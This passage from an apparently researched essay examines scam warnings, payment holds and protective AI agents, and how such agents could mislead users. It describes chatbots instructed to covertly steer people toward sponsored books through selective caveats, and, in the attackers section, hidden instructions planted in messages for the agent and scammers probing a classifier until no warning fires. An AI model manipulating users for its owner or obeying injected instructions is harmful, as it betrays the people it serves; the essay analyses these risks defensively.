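The behavioural warnings lost their effect within the experiment. When the fraudulent payment came first, the warnings reduced the share of people who made it by 8 percentage points, from 27% to 19%. When it came second, the reduction was 4 points, and when it came third there was none. Akesson and colleagues conclude that people became desensitised to the messages. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance may account for part of the decline, but warnings that might stop working after two payments are not very promising.

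The buttons kept working. In the best version, the buttons and risk-based warnings together reduced fraud from 27% to 5% when the fraud came first, and from 18% to 1% when it came third. The researchers describe this as a growing effect, from an 81% reduction to a 94% reduction. But when they added only the buttons to the control version, the reduction was about 56% at every position, so the safer conclusion is that the effect did not fade. A button may stay effective longer than a message because people can use it whenever they want to cancel, even if they no longer read anything around it.

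The type of scam mattered too. Behavioural warnings reduced fraud by 8 points for the laptop but only 1 point for the tax bill. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who feared legal trouble cared less about losing money. The fake bank call might be even harder to counter with a warning, because the caller has already told the victim that their savings are in danger. Warning them that they could lose their money might make them hurry to move it.

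#### How many people took part

The paper describes its sample as about 10,000 people, but it also reports that the researchers recruited 15,888, and it bases its results on 8,958. The earlier report from Open Banking helps explain the difference, because the researchers were aiming for 10,000 participants and had 8,606 when they wrote it. The 8,958 are the people who finished all three scenarios, and the other 6,930 presumably dropped out.

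Losing 44% of the people recruited could distort the comparison if, for instance, annoying versions of the app drove away impatient people. There is little sign of this, since the final groups were similar in size (1,105 to 1,147 people), age, sex, income and use of online banking. The people who finished may still have been more patient than the average bank customer.

### Making people look at the right words

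In the bank app, the most effective buttons reduced both fraudulent and genuine payments. Ideally, a warning would help people tell the two apart. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to do this in *Your Attention Please* with "attractors", features that draw the eye to the most important part of a message.

Researchers paid people online to review three games on different websites. They secretly ran the third site, which displayed what looked like a Windows message asking for permission to install Microsoft software. The message named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. More than 2,000 people saw one of 12 versions of the message.

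With an ordinary message, 63% of people installed the genuine software and 61% installed the suspicious version, so the strange spelling made almost no difference. One of the new messages moved a yellow highlight towards the publisher's name when the user tried to install the software, and disabled the install button for five seconds. With this message, 60% installed the genuine software but only 31% the suspicious version. Making people type out the publisher's name had much the same effect but took longer.

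A second experiment, in which a game requested access to all the files on the computer, gave weaker results. It had only 573 participants, and typing out the permission was the only feature that worked significantly better than the ordinary message. That difference was significant only when the researchers counted just the people who had agreed without noticing what the game requested.

The third experiment tested whether attractors would still work after repetition. Participants answered the same message repeatedly for several minutes, while the attractor drew attention to an unimportant line of text. Then the line changed to an instruction to choose the other answer. With an ordinary message, 14% of people noticed the instruction the first time it appeared. Putting the line in bright yellow on black, which had worked fairly well in the first experiment, raised this to only 15%. Attractors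 that made people wait or do something before continuing raised it to between 43% and 73%.

The task was artificial, and participants lost nothing by failing to notice. But the results suggest that bright colours attract attention mainly while they are new, and that people keep noticing something for longer if they have to respond to it. During a fake bank call, a personal AI might similarly highlight the caller's request to move money and have the user confirm that the request came from their bank.

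### Rules for designing a warning

Egelman and colleagues drew five rules from their experiment. A phishing warning should interrupt the user, offer clear choices, protect people who don't read it, look different from less serious warnings, and hide or alter the suspicious page so that its appearance can't reassure anyone. For a fake bank call, a personal AI could sound a loud alarm, show a distinctive screen reserved for serious threats, and offer a button to hang up and call the bank's real number. It could also mute the caller while the user reads, which would be the nearest equivalent to hiding the page.

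The reason for a warning has to be on the main screen, because hardly anyone looks further. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no one in Akhawe and Felt's Firefox data opened the technical details. Designers should add an extra click only if it makes people think. They should also remove warnings about low-risk events. In the bank app, removing them led people to make more genuine payments without a significant increase in fraud.

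Recent work on bank fraud mostly repeats this advice. John Gathergood, one of the economists behind the bank app experiment, has since worked with the consultancy Axiom Economics on the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent authorised push payments fraud*. According to Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*, that report recommends making the safest option the easiest one, fitting warnings to the type of payment, and not warning people too often. It also recommends emotional language and telling people how others avoided fraud. These last two recommendations fit less well with the experiment, in which warnings about losses and social norms had little effect and soon wore off.

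The report calls for randomised trials, and at least one is under way or complete. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2025) is a registered plan for a trial comparing general advice about fraud, advice about specific scams and a visual warning, each shown just before the user confirms a payment. The trial would also measure whether people understand the advice and whether it makes them overconfident, neither of which the earlier bank app experiment tested.

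Of the five rules, the hardest to follow in a conversation is to keep people safe even if they do not read the warning. A browser can cover a fake website, so the two shoppers who thought the site was broken were still safe. But a phone call continues until somebody ends it, so to protect a user who is too confused or frightened to act, the agent itself would have to cut off the caller or hold up the payment.

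## The view that the agent should block or delay, not just warn

A warning leaves the decision to the person under pressure. If a caller has spent half an hour telling someone that their savings are in danger, that person will judge the warning by what the caller has said. The cancel buttons in the British payment experiment probably helped people who already had doubts. People without doubts may need protection that doesn't depend on their judgment at that moment.

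UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, gave the Treasury several examples while arguing for a power to delay payments. In one, an 82-year-old woman it calls Mrs M asked her bank to send £475,000 to a man so he could buy a house. The bank recognised a romance scam and refused. She then suggested taking out a mortgage with him, buying the house herself, and moving the money back to her investment bank to send it from there. The investment bank refused too. A visit from the police and help from her family finally convinced her.

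Another customer, aged 76, lost £262,000 to a fake bitcoin investment even though her bank warned her and the police came to her branch. The bank blocked her account several times, but each time she went to the branch and had the block removed. She realised it was a scam only when the scammer stopped communicating.

UK Finance chose these cases to support its argument, so they cannot show how often warnings fail. But they do show that a block can fail too, if the customer can get it lifted by insisting.

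### From filtering to hard blocks

An agent could intervene in several ways, listed here roughly from the least to the most intrusive:

| Measure | Example | What the user can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent filtering | An email service moves a suspected scam to the spam folder | Look in the folder |
| Forced pause | A phone makes the user wait 30 seconds before continuing | Continue after the wait |
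| Hold on a payment | A bank keeps back a suspicious transfer for a few days | Answer the bank's questions, or try another bank |
| Block with an override | A bank blocks an account until the customer confirms the payments | Have the block removed |
| Block without an override | A browser refuses to open a site under strict HTTPS rules | Give up, or find another route |

It is debatable whether blocking is more intrusive than delaying. A spam filter takes none of the user's time, but someone who never learns that a message arrived cannot object to losing it. A block that the user can lift with one phone call may be less trouble than a hold of several days.

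Strict HTTPS rules let a website's owner instruct browsers to accept only secure connections to the site and give users no way past a certificate error. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a similar hard block that Android now has for some fake bank calls. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone uses the bank's app to check whether the bank is really calling, and hangs up if it is not. The first participants were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank.

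For both of these blocks, the website's owner or the bank has supplied the relevant fact, so the software doesn't need to recognise manipulation. This makes a hard block much easier to justify, but it also limits what the block can catch. A scammer who calls from an ordinary number and claims to work for the bank would presumably still get through.

### A 30-second pause

Some scammers pose as bank staff and persuade people to share their phone's screen, which lets the scammer see their banking details or guide them through a transfer. Android responds with a warning and a forced pause. According to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, the warning appears when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number not in their contacts.

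9to5Google reports that the warning fills most of the screen and tells the user not to follow the caller's instructions. One tap on a big red button ends the call and the screen sharing. Anyone who wants to continue has to wait 30 seconds, which Google says helps break the "spell" of the scammer's false urgency.

The phone only has to detect the combination of call, screen sharing and app, so it does not need to analyse what the caller is saying. The check happens entirely on the phone. It ignores calls with contacts, so people can still help their grandparents with a banking app, as Android Authority points out. But the warning won't appear if the scammer never asks the victim to share the screen.

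The feature works on Android 11 and later and is on by default for participating apps. Google first tested it in Britain with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, and said it would assess the results before a wider release. It has since added most major British banks and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States, where participants include Cash App and JPMorganChase.

When Google announced the American pilot, it gave only one result, that the British pilot had helped "thousands" of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It did not say how many people saw the warning, how many waited and continued, or how many of the calls were scams. If 5,000 people hung up, the warning works very well if 10,000 saw it, but hardly anyone heeded it if a million did.

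Google also gave no comparison with a version that had the button but no pause, so the button may account for most of the effect. Some evidence suggests that waiting helps. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment with fake Microsoft software, a five-second wait was part of a design that halved the number of suspicious installations. But nobody was talking to those participants while they waited, whereas a scammer can use the 30-second pause to tell the customer that the message is routine and should be ignored.

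### Holding a payment for days

Thirty seconds would probably not have changed Mrs M's mind. British banks can now hold some payments for much longer. They normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* has let them hold one until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer.

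The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and tell the customer why it is holding the payment. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, adds in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Once a bank is satisfied that a payment is genuine, it must send it without waiting out the four days.

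UK Finance's evidence suggests that few scams require such a long delay. At one bank that was already holding payments past the old deadline, staff confirmed 92% of the scams they found the same day they held the payment, and only about 5% after the next business day. But that 5% may account for a larger share of losses. UK Finance says investment and romance scams are likely to need more time, and investment scams made up only 6% of cases in 2021 but 22% of losses.

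Another bank cancelled every payment that it could not resolve by the old deadline, which happened with 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8% of all alerts, and in the remaining 30% the bank never learned what they did next. Some had probably decided not to pay. Others may have sent the money through a bank with weaker checks, as Mrs M tried to do.

#### How many payments are affected

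The Regulatory Policy Committee reviews the British government's estimates of what new rules will cost. Its report *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) cites an estimate that 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total, would raise a fraud alert. Banks would hold only some of these payments beyond the old deadline.

UK Finance told the Treasury that long holds would affect at most 1 in 1.4 million payments, assuming that a tenth of alerts led to one. That figure is mistaken, because UK Finance put alerts at 0.04% to 0.2% of payments, and a tenth of that is between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 5,000. Long holds would still be rare for any one customer, but hundreds of times more common than UK Finance said.

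It is hard to tell how well the delays have worked. The RPC rated the plan for monitoring them as weak. Losses from comparable payment scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after October 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). But banks also had to start refunding most victims that month, and the evaluation covered the refunds without considering the delay law.

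Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) describes one firm that started holding risky payments and then had losses of about half what it had forecast. The firm had also introduced new detection models and more warnings, so the holds may explain only part of the difference. Some scammers may also have changed tactics. Losses from scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and the delay law does not cover those payments because it applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom.

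### Abandoned payments in Australia

National Australia Bank (NAB) shows customers an alert when a payment is out of character or looks like a scam. In the first months, customers abandoned 12% of the payments that triggered one (NAB, 2023). Between October 2024 and March 2025, customers received almost a million alerts and abandoned payments worth A$195 million, while the bank itself stopped or recovered A$48 million (NAB, 2025).

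Customers who saw a warning abandoned A$195 million in payments, four times the A$48 million that NAB stopped or recovered. This is not good evidence against blocking, because the two amounts are not comparable. NAB had identified the A$48 million as going to scammers, while the A$195 million includes any payment that a customer decided against after checking the details, whether or not it was a scam.

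Another Australian system, Confirmation of Payee, shows how big that difference can be. It warns customers when the name they enter does not match the name on the account. The Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) reports that customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a mismatch. Just over 10,000 of these, or about 2%, were going to accounts listed by the industry's financial crime exchange. The list must be missing some scammers' accounts, so the true share of scams was probably higher, but many of the other customers may just have mistyped a name.

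NAB's figures also have no comparison group, so they cannot show how many customers would have abandoned the payment anyway. They cannot show how many later paid the same person in another way, either.

### An agent that knows its user

Banks have to make these decisions with little information. In *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*, Chris Sheehan, who runs investigations at NAB, notes that a bank cannot see the calls and messages a customer gets from a criminal before trying to pay. A personal AI could see both the messages and the payment, and would also know more about the user.

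*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025; revised June 2026) takes this idea furthest. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, once tried to phone a great-aunt but kept finding her voicemail full. She had let it fill up on purpose because there were so many phone scams that she no longer trusted herself to answer, and her daughter screened everything for her. Gwern expects to need similar help within a few years, as AI makes scams more convincing.

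A guardian angel would be a model trained to imitate one person's values, preferences and personality. It would learn from that person's emails, chats and other records, and keep training on new ones. It would screen all of the person's messages, acting on its own when it was confident and asking the person when it was not. It would train on each answer to avoid asking the same thing twice, and would eventually ask only a few hard questions a day.

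Gwern thinks such a model would also be harder to trick than an ordinary chatbot, which may obey instructions hidden in an email because it is built to serve anyone. A model with a settled identity would treat the email as something to read rather than obey, much as a person does. This is speculation, and Gwern rates the proposal only as "possible". Gwern also advises designers to aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month.

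One problem is that the great-aunt's daughter is useful because she is a different person. A perfect imitation of Mrs M would have sent the £475,000. Gwern wants the model to do what its user would do, only better, but it would need a way to tell the user's values from the user's mistakes. Asking the user does not solve this, because Mrs M would have said that she trusted her friend, and the model would have learned to treat him as trustworthy. An imitation might still help if it reflected what she wanted before she met him and the agent gave less weight to what she said afterwards.

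According to notes from the Secure Talk Podcast, MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland proposes "loyal agents" with a legal duty to serve their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers have. This duty would make it clearer whom the agent works for, but not whether it should block anything. Doctors and lawyers mostly give advice, which people can ignore. Pentland also seems to prefer leaving the decision to the user. In a talk covered in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), Pentland said technology should empower people, "Not by giving them answers or telling them what to do", but by helping them reflect.

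### Harmful acts and gradual changes of mind

Blocking works best against a specific act that happens at a definite moment, such as sending money, revealing a password or giving a stranger control of a computer. The agent can usually delay such an act without doing much harm if it turns out to be innocent.

A change of belief has no particular moment at which the agent could block or delay it. Suppose a chatbot spends months agreeing with a user's growing suspicion that their family is against them. No single reply would justify a block, and by the time the user stops speaking to a sister, the belief may be firm. The agent could hide some of the replies, but it would then be controlling what its user sees.

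Even when an agent can block the harmful act, the user may go on believing the manipulator. Mrs M's bank protected her money, but she kept looking for ways to send it. In another of UK Finance's cases, a man still wanted to pay for a fake investment after a police officer had visited him at home. His wife asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be there. After that visit, the man accepted that he had been wrong and thanked the bank. The delay helped because it gave people he knew time to talk to him. A protective agent could likewise hold a payment and, with the user's advance permission, call a relative.

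### The cost of a mistaken block

A mistaken hold can do much more damage than a mistaken warning. Suppose that a payment has a probability *p* of being a scam, that the user would lose *L* if it were, and that holding it would prevent a share *s* of such losses. If delaying an honest payment costs *C*, a hold does more good than harm when

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *s* × *L*).

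Assuming that a hold would prevent half of scams involving a £5,000 payment, the agent should hold such a payment whenever the chance of a scam is above about 2%, if the delay would cause only £50 worth of trouble. If the delay would lose the user a flat and cost £2,000, the chance has to be above 44%. The decision therefore depends on how urgent the payment is as well as how suspicious it looks. The user can tell the agent how urgent it is, but a scammer will have coached the user to say that it is very urgent.

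British banks also have a financial reason to hold more payments than their customers would like, although annoyed customers can move to another bank. A bank that lets a scam through may have to refund the victim, but if it delays an honest payment, it owes the customer only the resulting interest and charges, and nothing for other losses such as a missed investment. The government estimated that the delay law would bring net benefits of £87.7 million, of which £86.3 million would be savings for banks on refunds.

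### Paternalism and choosing the rules in advance

Blocking can also be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, it is right to pull them back, since they do not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought others should warn them and let them decide.

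The victim of a fake bank call is like the person on Mill's unsafe bridge, because they want to protect their savings and are about to lose them. But an agent can seldom be certain that the call is fake. And if someone realises that a friend may be using them and decides to give the friend money anyway, Mill would have let them take that risk.

A common reply is that people can choose the rules themselves, in advance, while they are calm. Someone might tell their agent to hold any payment over £1,000 to a new recipient for a day, and to call their daughter about it. The agent would then carry out the user's own decision, much as the great-aunt's daughter did. This is often called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

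Some people seem to want this. In NAB's 2023 survey of 2,000 Australian adults, four in ten were "extremely willing" to accept slower payments in return for better protection from scammers. Android's Advanced Protection lets people turn on a set of restrictions with one switch. The Regulatory Review's *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI* proposes a legal right for consumers to set explicit limits on their own AI agents. British banks, by contrast, can delay payments without this kind of consent. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out, but consumers cannot.

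A rule chosen in advance has to be hard to undo, or the scammer will tell the victim to switch it off. The agent could wait a day before accepting a change to the rule, or require the user's daughter to agree. But then it might also delay an honest payment in an emergency the user had not foreseen. People who are sure they would never fall for a scam may not set any rules.

Choosing in advance also helps less against slow manipulation, because the user may never have had a calm moment to choose. A controlling partner might have helped set up the agent and added themselves to its list of trusted people.

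## The view that a protective agent is another source of influence

If people heed a protective agent, whoever decides what it flags can influence what they believe, what they buy and whom they trust. The company that makes the agent has a much larger opportunity to do this than, for example, a controlling partner who helps set it up.

On this view, people will heed an agent only if they trust it enough to take its word over a caller's or a friend's. But a trusted agent affects more than how its user responds to scams, because calling one offer suspicious makes the other offers look better. So as an agent gets better at protecting its user, it also gets better at steering them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who built AI Watchdog, accept that this applies to their own software. They call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and warn that someone with other motives could use it to steer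 people.

The claim about trust is the weakest part of the argument. Someone warned about a fake bank call doesn't need to trust the agent much, because they can check with the bank. Trust matters more in cases such as a friend's guilt-trip, where the user can only weigh the agent's opinion against the friend's. The worry therefore applies more to everyday persuasion than to scams.

There is good evidence that an AI can use the same skills to protect people or mislead them. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), an AI model's personalized replies moved people's beliefs towards the facts by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.1 in the control group. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about,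 then had them chat with a model that argued either for or against it. The model was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it.

An agent could mislead its user because it makes mistakes, because its owner profits from misleading them, because an attacker exploits it, or because the user stops judging things independently. Each cause has a different remedy.

### Honest mistakes

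In *Feeling the Facts*, Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor is sometimes wrong. Their 34 participants, all university staff or students, watched two sets of eight short video clips. During one set they wore a smartwatch that buzzed and briefly showed a correction when a clip made a false claim, such as that a man had built a car powered by radio waves. The researchers decided in advance when the watch would buzz, made it wrong about one clip in eight, and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

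Participants rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 7. With the watch, average belief in the false claims fell from 3.6 to 2.4, whereas without it, belief ended at 3.9. But when the watch buzzed at a true claim, belief in that claim fell by about one point, while belief in other true claims rose by about one and a half. Some participants admitted waiting for the buzz before making up their minds.

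A mistaken buzz therefore lowered belief in a true claim by about 2.5 points, and a correct one lowered belief in a false claim by about 1.5 points. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the watch does more good than harm only when more than about 60% of its buzzes are correct. This figure is rough because it depends on just 31 ratings of wrongly flagged claims.

Early research on AI fact-checkers found a similar problem. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

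The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, but ChatGPT's did not. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points, and when ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points. The human fact-checks worked mainly by making people believe true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely confirm. ChatGPT's poor information may therefore explain the result better than any distrust of AI.

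Later models can search the web and are right much more often. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. They came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, but they also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. Participants rated each headline before and after the chat, so some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. Still, the results suggest that better models make fewer mistakes but don't make people much better at catching the ones that remain.

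#### When the agent misses something

An agent can also mislead people by staying silent. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more credible. In one of their experiments, 1,568 social media users decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Those who saw no warnings would consider sharing 30% of the false headlines. Another group, who saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, would consider sharing 16% of the stamped ones but 36% of the false ones without a stamp.

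Each stamp reduced sharing by about 14 points, and each missing stamp increased it by about 6. If these effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase their sharing overall. But people would probably read less into a missing stamp if they knew that the checkers covered very little. Both effects were much smaller in an earlier experiment that used a less prominent label and asked about accuracy.

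It is reasonable to find an unflagged message more credible, as long as one knows how much the agent misses. Suppose that a share *q* of messages are manipulative, and that the agent flags a share *d* of these and a share *f* of honest messages. The chance that an unflagged message is manipulative is then

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

If 10% of messages are manipulative and the agent flags 60% of those and 2% of honest ones, about 1 in 23 unflagged messages is manipulative. A user who believes the agent catches 99% of manipulative messages will put the share at about 1 in 900.

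In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, the problem disappeared when headlines that had been checked and found true were stamped "TRUE", because people could then see which headlines nobody had checked. A protective agent can't copy this so easily, because it can seldom confirm that a friend is sincere, whereas a fact-checker can confirm that an event happened. The agent could display "checked, nothing found", but many users would probably read that as "safe".

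### The owner's interests

Companies such as OpenAI and Meta, whose assistants already shop for people, have an obvious reason to care what their users buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much an assistant could influence those choices. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly made one in five of the books "sponsored" and promoted these in different ways:

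| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

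The last column shows what share of the books people identified as promoted really were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with the search page, a chatbot made little difference until it had instructions to persuade, which nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Only 22% of the people whom it openly tried to persuade noticed any bias. The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 points, which could be due to chance. Some people may not notice such labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), about half of the participants asked about a "sponsored" icon in a chatbot's replies had not seen it.

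With protective agents in mind, the most worrying detail is that the chatbots attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones. Of the 11 tactics that Salvi and colleagues examined, this was the best predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book, ahead of every kind of praise. The researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the link. But a protective agent's job is to attach warnings to other people's offers. It could favour its owner's partners without praising them or lying, by flagging their competitors' sales talk slightly more often. Because of the implied truth effect, the partners' unflagged offers would look as if they had passed a check.

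Books are cheap, and participants weren't spending their own money, so an assistant might have less influence over the choice of a car. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser could promote whatever suited the customer best, which should make persuasion easier.

Outsiders would also find it hard to notice the steering. *Straight to the Product* (2026) compared people's conversations with AI assistants with their later visits to 20 large online retailers. People went to the products the assistant had named, but 89% of visits after a recommendation showed no link from the assistant. Most followed a web search, often for the product's name. The store therefore usually can't tell that an assistant played a part, though some people would have looked for the product anyway.

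Owners can have political interests too. An agent might flag "emotional pressure" in one party's fundraising emails more readily than in the other's. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that such an agent could influence even users who disliked its politics. Their chatbots had left-wing or right-wing instructions and sources, and participants saw the names of outlets such as Breitbart or Mother Jones beforehand. Chatbots with opposing politics still changed participants' trust in headlines. They were less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were also politically distant from the participant.

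#### A security tool that collected conversations

Some companies have already used protective software for their own purposes. The security firm Koi found that eight browser extensions from one publisher, with more than eight million users in total, were collecting people's conversations with AI chatbots. The extensions included an ad blocker and a security tool called Urban Browser Guard. Most carried a "Featured" badge from the Chrome or Edge store, which users could easily take as a sign of quality.

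The most popular one, Urban VPN Proxy, advertised an "AI protection" feature that would warn people about sharing sensitive data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*, it kept collecting users' AI conversations even when they turned this protection off. The operator is affiliated with a data broker, and Koi reported that the company shared the conversations for marketing analytics. This case involved data collection rather than biased warnings, but it shows that a business can profit from people's wish for protection while acting against them.

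A company whose agent steered its users would also risk its reputation, because people mind being steered. At the end of the book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could decide again after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book then fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1 point among those who had used the search page. The drop was small, and it happened only because the researchers told participants about the sponsorship, which a company would have no reason to do.

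### Attackers and fake warnings

The fake bank call is a false warning, since the caller claims to be protecting the victim's savings. Once people are used to an agent's alerts, criminals could imitate those too. A web page might show a fake version of the agent's alarm with a large "call your bank" button, like the prominent buttons that worked so well in the British bank app, but this one would connect the user to the criminal.

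Many people might well fall for a fake alert, as they did for the fake Windows message from "Miicr0s0ft". Putting a secret picture, chosen by the user, on every genuine alert might not help much, since most of the bank customers in the study by Schechter and colleagues carried on when the picture was missing. Teaching users to ignore any phone number in an alert and call the one on their bank card would probably be safer.

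An attacker could also interfere with the real agent. The agent has to read the user's incoming messages, so anyone who can message the user could hide instructions for the agent in the text. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which manipulative designs on test websites worked on AI agents, so software that watches for manipulation may need protection from it too. An attacker could also tamper with the agent through software updates. Many Urban VPN users did not know that their extension had started collecting conversations, because it had updated automatically. The publisher made that change, but an attacker who had taken over a publisher's account could do the same.

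Sometimes the attacker only needs the agent to stay silent. A scammer with a copy of the agent could try different scripts until one triggered no warning, then tell the victim, "If this were a scam, your assistant would have warned you." The evidence for this route is less direct than for the others, because these studies did not measure how people respond to forged warnings from an agent they have come to trust.

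### Growing dependence

People may also get worse at judging things for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they tried to tell real news items from AI-generated ones. In each session, participants judged some items, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21% on average. But by week 4, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

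The decline may not mean participants had lost any skill. Rani and colleagues also tested people without help before each conversation, and found no significant change on those items over the month. The decline appeared only on the items people judged just after using the chatbot. Perhaps they stopped making an effort once they had received help, or were tired by then. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have become bored and careless without it.

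A better test would include people without AI help and check everyone again later. *Althea* (2026) does both for fact-checking. It compares two forms of AI assistance with two baselines, and retests people ten days later without the system.

Dependence isn't always bad. Few people could sort a day's spam as well as their email service does, and they lose little by never learning. Dependence matters more with manipulation because a lot of it happens where the agent can't listen, such as at a family dinner. An agent that screened every message would leave its user with very little practice at spotting manipulation alone. Someone who no longer forms an opinion before the agent does is also less likely to notice the agent's mistakes, its owner's bias or a forged alert.

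### Whether a warning can manipulate

A warning can itself be manipulative. A frightening warning is not always manipulative, since it is reasonable to fear a real danger. But if an agent estimates a 3% chance that a call is a scam and displays "You are about to lose your savings", it is using fear much as a scammer does.

The same test applies to the agent and to the people it watches. An attempt to influence the user passes if they would still make the same choice after learning who was trying to influence them, why and how, and having any false statements corrected. The car dealer's remark about low fuel consumption passes, but the invented rival buyer does not. Google's alert about the fake bank call passes because it gave a true reason and was open about trying to stop the payment. The exaggerated warning fails because a user who knew the real odds might only want to ask the caller some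 questions.

Salvi and colleagues came close to running this test when they told people which books were sponsored and let them decide again whether to keep their book. Most people who had kept it the first time kept it again. But they could exchange it only for a dollar, not for another book, so nobody knows how many would have chosen a different book if they had been told at the start.

Chrome's redesigned certificate warning is a harder case. It worked without people understanding it, so it arguably exploited their habit of not reading. Most people would probably approve if the warning had saved them from an attack, but they might object if they learned that it was usually a false alarm.

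Selective flagging needs a further test, because each warning can be fair while the overall pattern is unfair. The test is to keep a message's wording the same and change who benefits from it. If the agent flags "only two left at this price" when it comes from a competitor of the agent's owner, it should also flag it when it comes from the owner's business partner. An agent may reasonably treat a known scammer differently from an old friend, so the test should change only things that ought not to matter, such as who pays the owner. The agent's own messages should go through the same detector. If "act now to protect your account" looks manipulative coming from a stranger, the agent needs a good reason to use the phrase.

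### Safeguards and their limits

#### Independence and open weights

AI Watchdog is separate from the chatbot it monitors, so the chatbot's maker does not judge its own product. But the maker of an independent monitor can still have its own interests. Urban VPN's publisher, for example, was independent of the chatbot companies and collected their users' conversations. A monitor made by a rival AI company might find fault too readily.

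AI Watchdog's classifier is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test the numbers that determine how it works. This makes hidden biases easier to find, but it also lets scammers practise against the classifier. The weights are only part of the system, and the maker still writes the model's instructions and sets the confidence level that triggers a warning. In the book experiment, the same model could describe the books neutrally or push the sponsored ones, depending on its instructions. Two of the five models tested, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3, have open weights, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five in how well they persuaded people.

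#### Processing on the device

Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it essential that the monitor eventually run on the user's own device, because it has to read everything. They cite a survey in which 82% of users considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that collected these conversations could also learn whom to target. In their own experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a chatbot's slanted recommendations and reported noticing less manipulation.

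The classifier they used has 70 billion parameters, which is too many for an ordinary phone, though smaller models may now do the job well enough. Running an agent entirely on someone's phone protects privacy, but it does not prevent biased warnings, because the agent's owner can still instruct it whom to flag.

#### Asking questions

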